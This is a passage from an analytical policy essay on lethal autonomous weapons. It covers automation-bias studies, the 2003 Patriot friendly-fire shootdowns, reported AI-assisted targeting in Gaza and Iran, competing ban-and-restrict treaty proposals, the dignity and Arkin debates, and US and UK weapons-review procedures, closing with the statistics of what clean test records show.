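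Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) came closer to the military case in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. In two experiments, more than 500 people briefly saw aerial images and decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. They then heard a robot's opinion before choosing whether to fire. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information. People still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

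Automation bias varies with people's experience of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice they could take or ignore. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training helps, but that a short course might increase over-reliance.

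None of these participants was a trained officer with real lives at stake, and an image shown briefly on a screen is a poor substitute for an intelligence file. The experiments don't measure how often a military reviewer would wrongly agree with a machine, but they make it unsafe to assume that human review catches most of the machine's errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Real crews made similar mistakes during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The classification criteria were too broad, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly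 did not work. The board also criticised the crew's training, which focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The approval step failed in this case. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) explains that the operators brought their launchers to readiness without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

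The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and noted that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some sixty Patriot units, which created millions of chances for the radars to misidentify a friendly aircraft. This is the same situation as in the worked example, but with a far lower error rate and far more objects.

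The Tornado shootdown is therefore an established case of a person approving a machine's mistake, but it does not prove automation bias in the strict sense. A crew with one minute to decide, a screen showing an incoming missile and no other information might fire even if they were suitably wary of computers.

### Gaza and Iran

The systems that armed forces reportedly used in Gaza and Iran are decision-support systems, so their defenders can always say that a person made the decision. The dispute in both cases is about what that person did.

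The Israeli military has acknowledged that it uses software called the Gospel to recommend targets, which a human analyst then checks. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reports more serious claims about a second system, Lavender, from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They alleged that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said that they spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man, even though the army knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If both figures were right and the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake.

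Israel's military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that it uses no AI system to identify militants and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts agree in detail, which makes them somewhat more credible, but outsiders have not seen the records that would show how long the reviews took. It is established that AI-assisted targeting has been used in Gaza, but the claim that reviews took twenty seconds remains an allegation.

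For Iran, the scale of the first day is well documented. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this is a poor guide to the time spent on any single target, since many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared part of the list before the war.

The use of Maven is also established, but the claim that reliance on it contributed to the Minab strike still rests on statements by unnamed officials. If staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, they made the mistake that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured in students who stopped watching the gauges when their aid gave no alert. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system proposed the school as a target, or how long anybody looked at it. The US commander's statement that humans made the final decisions may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether those humans had the time and information to reject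 a bad target.

Approval gives a human reviewer more control when the reviewer has evidence that the machine did not supply and enough time to examine it. An officer can catch an error in the database by checking a recent satellite image of the target, but not by rereading the database entry.

### The objection that people are too slow

Singapore's point about air defence is correct, though limited. A person cannot usefully approve each shot at a missile that will arrive in a few seconds, so a rule requiring such approval would leave the ship or city undefended.

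According to the ICRC, IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself, and they can do much of that beforehand. The crew of a warship with a Phalanx gun can decide when to switch it on, and can switch it off when a friendly helicopter approaches. This works well at sea because few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile, so there are few chances for a mistake. It worked less well for the Patriot because thousands of friendly aircraft shared the sky. The need for fast defence is therefore a reason to make the human decision earlier and to set stricter limits on where and when a crew may leave the system in automatic mode.

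Jammed drones are a harder case because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. An obvious remedy is a drone that can finish the attack alone. If the pilot has already locked onto a vehicle, the drone only carries out the pilot's choice. But if the army sends the drone to find any matching vehicle after the link is lost, nobody can approve the attack or call it off. People can then control the attack only through limits set before launch, such as a small search area, a short flight, a narrow list of targets and a device that disables the drone after a set time.

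Soldiers at the front can fairly reply that a small search area is of little use against moving targets, and that an enemy without such scruples will hit more targets. This disadvantage is real, and it grows as jamming improves. But however useful a wide, unsupervised search would be, the attacker must still be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, even when the radio link is jammed. In the illustration above, an army that knew its drone would probably hit at least one civilian vehicle in 100 square kilometres could not excuse itself by saying that the pilot had lost the signal.

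## Which weapons to ban, which to restrict, and whether new law is needed

Most governments that want new rules would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Its supporters disagree about which weapons belong in which tier. Russia and a few others see no need for new prohibitions because international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon.

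### What belongs in each tier

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, because it thinks both carry an unacceptable risk of violating IHL. It would allow other autonomous weapons but limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that target people and, according to A News, weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch supports the structure of the GGE's draft but wants to extend the bans to weapons that target people. It also wants the draft to refer to international human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war.

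"Unpredictable" and "not meaningfully controlled" overlap, but they aren't the same. A munition that circles over a valley all afternoon, reliably attacks every truck it finds and can't be recalled is highly predictable. A ban on unpredictable weapons might therefore not cover it, while a ban on weapons without meaningful control probably would. The opposite case is a drone with erratic software and a good radio link, which nobody can predict but a pilot can stop. The practical difference is smaller than these cases suggest, because the ICRC would restrict the munition through its limits on area and duration.

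| Proposal | What it would ban | What it would require of other autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people | Limits on targets, area, duration, situations and scale |
| Stop Killer Robots | Weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control | Restrictions on their use |
| Human Rights Watch | The weapons banned in the GGE's draft, plus those that target people | The draft's measures for human control and judgement |
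| GGE draft, December 2025 | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL, including those whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit | Human judgement and control, a defined perimeter and military targets only |
| Agreed elements, September 2026 | Largely what IHL already forbids | Control and human judgement, with a shorter list of measures |

### How the bans became weaker

The GGE's December draft prohibited the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for other reasons. It prohibited attacks on civilians with LAWS and any use of LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. States were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few needed for training and countermeasures.

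Most of this was already law. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a sentence forbidding such attacks with lethal autonomous weapons added nothing. The rule on making and stockpiling weapons was more useful because a state could break it long before attacking anyone.

The version that states adopted in September 2026 was even weaker. In a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the ICRC's delegate said that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support throughout the talks but was missing from the final text. Brazil complained about the same omission and about the loss of references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Austria blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. In another UN transcript, the Philippines regretted the deletion of a paragraph that, judging by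 its number, was probably the one on making and stockpiling.

France and Spain told the preparatory meeting that the report confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that the report did not reflect that approach. Both descriptions are defensible, because the report contains both prohibitions and regulations but prohibits only weapons that are already unlawful. The ICRC's delegate called the report a missed opportunity because it recalled general rules of IHL instead of giving specific guidance to those who develop and use the weapons. Articles of War, a blog on the law of armed conflict based at West Point, had already published a post saying that the report did little more than restate existing IHL.

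The deleted December wording would have stated explicitly that an attacker must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects as well as limit them. Without it, a government can more easily defend a poorly understood weapon by pointing out that its attacks have so far gone well. The deletion did not legalise unpredictable weapons, though, because, as Panama pointed out, the agreed elements are not binding and cannot weaken the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

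### The argument for new law

Supporters of new law argue that states need specific rules for autonomous weapons. IHL requires judgements about particular attacks, but they say users of these weapons may not know what, when or where the weapon will strike. They add that states disagree about what their existing duties require in that situation.

**IHL requires judgements about particular attacks.** Hardly anyone disputes this. According to A News, the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and even Russia considers human control important. It is harder to decide how much one judgement can cover. An officer who orders an artillery barrage judges the barrage as a whole, not each shell, and an officer who launches a drone could claim to do the same for its entire mission. If a single "attack" can last six hours and cover a hundred square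 kilometres, the duty to judge each attack restrains very little. Limiting the size of the mission would make that duty more restrictive.

**Users may not know what the weapon will strike, or when or where.** The ICRC considers this likely and says AI makes it worse, particularly AI that can respond differently to the same input. It offers no measurements, and its claim treats separate problems as one. Even if a munition works perfectly, its user may not know which of twenty military trucks it will hit. An unreliable munition may also hit something that isn't a military truck. Making the search area smaller helps with both problems but doesn't fix faulty software.

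According to a UN transcript, one delegate correctly replied that the legal standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction. Soldiers can lawfully shell a trench without knowing exactly who is in it. But they know where and roughly when the shells will land, so they can check that place shortly before firing. Someone who sends a drone to search a whole district for several hours cannot do that. This uncertainty is a good reason to limit the area and duration of a weapon's use, but a weaker reason to ban the weapon, unless it remains unpredictable even within tight limits.

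**States interpret their existing duties differently.** According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said on the day the report was adopted that the paragraphs with the word "must" only reflect duties each state already has, and that Türkiye did not accept them as settled customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Türkiye, the United States, India and Israel are not parties to the First Additional Protocol, which contains the most detailed rules on precautions and indiscriminate attacks. Many of the Protocol's rules bind these states as custom, but they can dispute which ones and how far.

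Austria told the United Nations preparatory meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The United States said there that the group needed more time to spell out how existing international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review. It did not conclude that new law was necessary, but its request suggests that not everyone already knows what the law requires.

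The best reply is that governments disagree about most of IHL. They have argued for decades about how much civilian harm is excessive, without anyone proposing a separate treaty on proportionality for each new missile. New wording would also create new disagreements. Türkiye, for example, already reads the agreed phrase on control and human judgement narrowly.

The conclusion that states need specific rules follows from the other steps in the argument only if softer measures would fail. States could clarify their duties without accepting new ones. In 2021 Portugal proposed a compendium of how existing international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and the United States proposed working on a code of conduct, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The organisation opposed voluntary measures because it thought they would help the weapons come into widespread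 use. In 2026 the United States suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they implement their obligations, and India supported similar exchanges.

These suggestions would help governments that want to comply but don't know how, but they would do much less about a government that prefers a permissive interpretation. The main advantage of a specific rule is that others can tell when somebody breaks it. If a treaty said that an autonomous weapon may attack only tanks and other inherently military objects, a drone programmed to attack delivery vans would violate it, whether or not the attack was proportionate. But a specific rule can fit some situations badly. A one-hour limit might be too lenient over a crowded town and needlessly strict over an empty stretch of sea.

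Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, by a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that policymakers are considering several options besides a binding treaty and no action. Switzerland, for example, wants a legally binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding rules with political commitments. Norway wants a mixture of prohibitions, regulations and guidelines. The November 2026 conference left that choice to two more years of work. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons can be prohibited under international humanitarian law and which can only be regulated.

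### The position that existing law is enough

Russia holds the simplest version of this position. It told the United Nations preparatory meeting that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing argument for further preventive restrictions or bans, and that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. It added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harmful effects.

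Russia is right that autonomous weapons are not in a legal vacuum, but its position is weak because it leaves the methods of control to each state. If one army considers a search area the size of a city to be adequate control, other governments have no agreed standard for objecting until the weapon hits an unlawful target. Even then, the army can blame a malfunction or bad luck. Russia has an obvious interest in keeping this freedom, given what investigators found in the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, but other states share that interest, and the argument would need an answer whoever made it.

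The American position is less absolute. In the same meeting, the United States supported a detailed, multi-year discussion of how IHL applies and what measures states should take, and it praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment. Yeni Safak reports that the United States, like Russia, opposed a binding agreement in November. So the United States accepts that the law needs more explanation but would rather not add new obligations.

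India worries that rules might impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. This concern seems more relevant to a broad ban on developing autonomous functions than to a limit on what a finished weapon may attack. The ICRC argues that clear rules would help developers by sparing them costly redesigns and reducing their legal risks. That is plausible for a company selling to several countries that interpret the law differently, but only if those countries join the same treaty.

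Singapore said that many people see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. A treaty could still stop its members from making, buying or hosting prohibited weapons. But it would not protect civilians from the army of a state that refused to join, and members at war with that state would be under pressure to leave. The case for a treaty therefore depends partly on how much military advantage states would have to give up.

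The ICRC's preferred precedent, the ban on blinding lasers, is encouraging but probably an easy case, because it covers one cruel effect and armies had other ways to stop a soldier. Autonomy is useful in many weapons, and more so when an enemy jams radio signals. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people is closer to the precedent than a ban on all weapons that can choose a target.

### The argument from human dignity

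If engineers built a machine that followed IHL perfectly, all of these legal arguments would lose force, but the moral argument from dignity would not. The ICRC states it briefly, as an objection to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, developed it in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if such machines saved lives on average. If so, he argued, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

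The idea is that killing a person is serious enough that another person should at least consider whether to do it. Software that matches a human shape with a stored profile cannot understand what it means to kill someone, and it will not spare anyone out of pity. Soldiers who have the legal right to shoot sometimes decide not to, perhaps because the enemy is half-dressed, terrified or obviously harmless. No one can make that exception if a machine makes the final choice.

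The usual objection to the dignity argument is that war already kills people without anyone considering them as individuals. A gunner who fires artillery at coordinates from twenty kilometres away doesn't consider the victims, and IHL generally lets soldiers attack enemy combatants without weighing the value of each life. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and she advises their opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

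An officer decided to launch the drone, just as an officer decided to shell those coordinates. Defenders of the argument can cite the decision to shell as a difference only if the drone's user knew much less about the people in danger. The argument is therefore strongest when a machine replaces a soldier who would have seen the victim and could have held fire, and much weaker when the alternative is a bomb dropped on the same building.

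### Arkin's argument that machines might behave better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued nearly the opposite in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thinks machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait to fire until it is certain of its target, even if the enemy shoots first. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It may have better sensors than a soldier and combine their data faster, and it could record and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

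Arkin's evidence about human behaviour includes a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth reported mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging property. As a remedy, he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any attack that would break them.

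The survey shows that soldiers set a low standard in some respects, but it doesn't show that a machine can meet it. Checking a rule is easy once a person has been correctly identified as a wounded soldier, a farmer or an attacker. Making that identification is difficult, and the governor depends on it. Arkin accepted that the technology was not ready. He supported a moratorium until machines could perform at least as well as people, but opposed a permanent ban because it might prevent the development of technology that would save civilians.

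In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians better in certain circumstances. Russia made a much stronger claim in September 2026 but gave no evidence for it. The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to distrust promises that new weapons will protect civilians, but it doesn't settle Arkin's question. Those conflicts were fought mostly with weapons that people aimed, and nobody knows how the same wars would have gone with different ones.

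A lower rate of mistakes might not mean fewer deaths, either. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and wrongly hit civilians in 4 of them. Machines with half that error rate would wrongly hit civilians in 2 attacks out of 100. But if the machines are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, the army might attack 300 times and wrongly hit civilians in 6 of those attacks. Arkin's argument is about how well a machine behaves in a given attack, but the total harm also depends on how many attacks commanders order.

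Soldiers commit some crimes out of panic or rage, but they commit others because their superiors order them to. Arkin wanted robots to be able to refuse unlawful orders, but the government that orders a massacre may also control the robots' software. A human army includes people who might refuse, leak the order or miss on purpose. An army that replaced them with machines could lose that protection, even if the original engineers had programmed the machines carefully.

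Heyns and Arkin disagree most sharply about a machine that would kill fewer civilians. On Arkin's view, refusing to use it would sacrifice people for a principle, while on Heyns's view, some ways of killing may be wrong even when fewer people die. Testing the software cannot settle this disagreement, but governments do not have to settle it today, because nobody has shown that such a machine exists. Even Arkin's position is compatible with a ban that states could reconsider if the evidence changed.

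### Testing the ban on a sentry gun

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would cover the development and use of LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, whether of civilians or of wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom IHL also protects.

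A gun guarding a closed border is probably the best case against this ban. The area is small, fences and signs keep most civilians out, and the gun never leaves its post. Catholic Online describes a South Korean sentry robot, the SGR-1, that uses heat and light sensors to detect intruders on the border with North Korea. People control it remotely, but the article says it can also decide to kill by itself. The article is an old secondary source and doesn't report that the robot has ever shot anyone autonomously.

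If the gun fires by itself at any human shape, the ICRC's wording clearly bans it. The agreed elements contain no such ban, so the gun's owner could argue that the closed area makes its use lawful. That argument has some force in wartime, when almost everyone who approaches the line might be an enemy soldier. But the exceptions are the most important people to recognise. A defector, a lost farmer or a soldier trying to surrender may also walk towards the gun, and their heat signatures look much the same as an attacker's.

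The ban also weakens the defenders relatively little here. The strip between the two Koreas is about four kilometres wide and takes roughly an hour to cross on foot, so an operator who receives an alarm has time to look through the camera, call out a warning and decide whether to shoot. A gun that only detects people and leaves the shot to the operator would not be a LAWS. The case for automatic fire is stronger during a mass assault that cuts the communication lines, but an army could keep soldiers near the border for that emergency.

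In peacetime the gun is even harder to defend. As the ICRC notes, human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and crossing a fence alone doesn't meet that test. A CCW rule that covered only use in armed conflict might miss this situation, which is one reason to ban development as well. Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2* warns that police and border forces are likely to use autonomous weapons, and that migrants and other marginalised groups could suffer most. It quotes Malawi's fear that algorithms could encourage killing based on skin colour, gender or race. Even without such bias, a gun that shoots at every human shape could kill refugees, because they would be among the people most likely to cross.

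### Testing the ban on a vehicle with its crew inside

Consider a drone that searches for tanks and destroys one, killing the four people inside. The ICRC's ban on targeting people doesn't cover this attack, because the drone's target profile represents a tank and the presence of a person does not trigger it. The attack would also comply with the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature, and would be allowed if the user respected the other limits. The ICRC's rules would therefore prohibit a sentry gun that kills one soldier but allow a drone that kills four people in a tank.

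This distinction looks arbitrary if the reason for the ban is dignity. A crew attacked by the drone gets no more consideration than a soldier attacked by the gun, and nobody may have known that these particular people were in danger. The distinction makes much more sense if the reason is the risk of mistakes, because civilians rarely drive tanks but constantly appear in places where software searches for human shapes. This reason also has limits, since software that recognises only tanks will not detect a crew climbing out to surrender.

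The ban on targeting people isn't enough, because a drone that targets pickup trucks has an object as its target profile and so escapes the ban even if it kills whole families. The restriction to military objectives by nature would prohibit both that drone and one that looks for propane tanks, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently did. States removed this restriction from the draft before the final session, and the ICRC asked them to put it back. The restriction would still allow some of the most common autonomous weapons, including naval guns that shoot down missiles and munitions that home in on military radars.

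The ICRC's proposal would stop armies from using autonomous weapons against some targets they often want to attack, such as supply trucks, occupied buildings and bridges. These are lawful targets only because of how the enemy uses them or where they are. Armies could still attack them with a weapon aimed by a person. The restriction would most hurt an army whose pilots lose contact with their drones because of jamming.

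Some target profiles would be hard to classify under the ICRC's wording. A motorcycle is an object, but a program trained on pictures of moving motorcycles has probably learned to recognise the rider too, so its profile arguably represents a person. A weapon that follows a particular mobile phone's signal does not detect a human body, but the phone matters only because somebody is carrying it. The phrase "otherwise represents" seems broad enough to cover the phone. Negotiators should state in the treaty whether a motorcycle profile represents a person, since a manufacturer could otherwise describe a weapon that targets riders as one that targets vehicles.

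## Weapons reviews, testing and responsibility for errors

Government lawyers and engineers are usually the first to apply the law to a new weapon. They do this before any battle, which suits autonomous weapons because most human control over them has to come before launch. But they are reviewing a weapon their own government wants, mostly in secret, and anyone who later investigates a mistake will depend on the records they kept.

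### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a drone that hunts radars, reviewers would ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Reviewers assess the expected use, not every conceivable misuse, and an officer can still use an approved weapon unlawfully. They may also attach conditions, such as approving the drone for the open sea but not for cities.

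More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges the others to review weapons. The United States, which is not a party, reviews weapons under its own policy. Russia is a party, so it had to review the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews or even to announce that they have a review procedure.

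Only about twenty states are publicly known to have a formal procedure for reviewing new weapons. The real number may be higher, but many countries that buy drones probably have no lawyers and engineers who regularly do such reviews. Countries that buy a weapon have a duty to review it, as does the country that built it, but a buyer may not be allowed to see how the software works. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, stated for the record in United Nations talks that nothing in the final report of the Group of Governmental Experts should require anyone to share source code or training data.

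### When the software changes

A single review works well for an artillery shell, which doesn't change afterward, but drone software does change. Suppose an enemy starts covering its tanks with netting, and engineers retrain the drone's recognition program on new pictures. The program may find the hidden tanks but also start mistaking covered hay wagons for them. A small change to the code can have a large effect on what the drone attacks, so the number of lines changed is a poor guide to this risk.

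The simplest solution is to freeze the software after each review and approve every new version separately. But in wartime, old software may fail against new camouflage or jamming and become more dangerous to civilians. Most armed forces will therefore want a threshold below which an update needs no new review. That threshold is hard to set, and the people who first decide whether an update crosses it are often the ones who want the update in the field quickly.

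### The American procedure, step by step

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds approval by senior officials to the ordinary legal review. It applies to armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, but not to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore doesn't cover the cyber agents that worry Dubber and Lazar, and it most likely doesn't cover Maven either.

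The military service that wants the weapon first checks whether it is exempt from senior approval. Four kinds of system are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- weapons under an operator's supervision that fire only at objects to protect drones or other uncrewed vehicles and vessels
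- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

A Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits the second exemption. A border gun that fires at people by itself does not, because that exemption covers only weapons that attack objects. A drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own fits none of the four exemptions. The service must document any exemption before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use).

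Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three US defense officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. Both reviews also cover whether the AI follows the Defense Department's ethical principles.

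| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Equipment, training and procedures have demonstrated that they can |
| Limits | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks its operator | Not a separate check |
| People and objects that aren't targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | Not a separate check |
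| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | Not a separate check | They have adequate training and a clear way to switch functions on and off |
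| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. A military service can ask a working group of officials for advice on whether a change is large enough to require this.

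The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks attached to them, but not the services' duties to test the weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the directive. However, it removes the review in which senior officials would have noticed if a service had done either badly.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the easiest to apply too broadly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can work fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. Under the GGE's paragraph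 25, such a drone's status would depend on what it can do. Under the directive, it also depends on how its users intend to use it, so a standing order may be the only thing exempting it from the senior review. Commanders need approval to change that use, but outsiders can't check whether they have changed it.

Almost nothing about individual reviews is public. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the Pentagon's directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has actively used armed drones. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of waivers and to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

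### Changes since 2025

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce a new version of the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September without any reliable public report of a new text, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the procedure. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews make sense when the technology changes this fast, but 90 days is short. Gallego (2026), a letter from a Democratic senator, questioned whether anyone had properly analysed the dangers to American troops. It warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that the United States might lose access to foreign bases as a result.

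Under the directive on autonomous weapons, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards, and it approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, arguing that some of its work was redundant. No public evidence connects the cut to a faulty weapon, but with half the staff the office can examine fewer tests, or the same number less closely, while the armed forces are buying more autonomous systems.

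Hegseth has also sped up reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Approving officials must issue interim approvals if tests point to low or manageable risk. The Pentagon reissued the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

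A quick review can still be a good one, and delay also leads to deaths if drones are attacking a base that has no defence against them. A gun that shoots at small drones is also easier to review than a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. Using the same deadlines for both would be a problem, and the Pentagon may be moving in that direction. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a new Pentagon organisation will develop a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding of autonomous systems. It also describes one task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, so the people who judge whether a weapon is ready may belong to the unit that is waiting to use it.

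Software that chooses targets for people to approve is also becoming more important, and the directive largely doesn't cover it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without public disclosure. The doctrine envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. CSIS would treat the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring software like Maven into the directive's procedure. That would cover far more of what happened at Minab than another rule about drones, but senior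 officials would have many more systems to review.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom is a party to the Protocol, so its weapons reviews are a legal obligation as well as ministry policy. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews. The British policy of 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The term "context-appropriate" is as flexible here as in the GGE's draft, although the policy sounds stricter than the American one.

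The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, apply to AI throughout British defence, including decision-support software, and require senior officers to take responsibility for it. They cover more of the software that influences an attack than the American directive does, although the directive has a clearer sequence of approvals for weapons. Neither country normally publishes its reviews.

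### What a clean test record can show

If testers show a drone's software 300 civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them, its error rate could still be about 1%.

If the software wrongly attacks a fraction p of civilian vehicles and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 trials without an error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Software with a higher error rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty, so after 300 trials without an error, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. This doesn't mean that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% probability that it is lower, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew beforehand. Software with an error rate of 0.5% would pass the same test 22% of the time.

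Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. The last column below applies the resulting rate to the 200 civilian vehicles in the earlier example of a drone searching 100 square kilometres.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Expected wrongful attacks among 200 vehicles at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
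| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

A single error makes the result noticeably worse. If the software attacks one of the 300 vehicles, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred video frames of ten vehicles may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without an error would not rule out an error rate of up to 26%.

The results also do not apply to conditions that the testers left out. Suppose the software always mistakes one model of farm truck for a tank, and that truck makes up 0.2% of the traffic where the testers sampled vehicles. A random sample of 300 vehicles has a 55% chance of including none of these trucks. In a farming district where they make up a tenth of the civilian traffic, the drone would then attack a tenth of that traffic. A few trials in the farming district would find the fault much sooner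 than more trials on the original roads.

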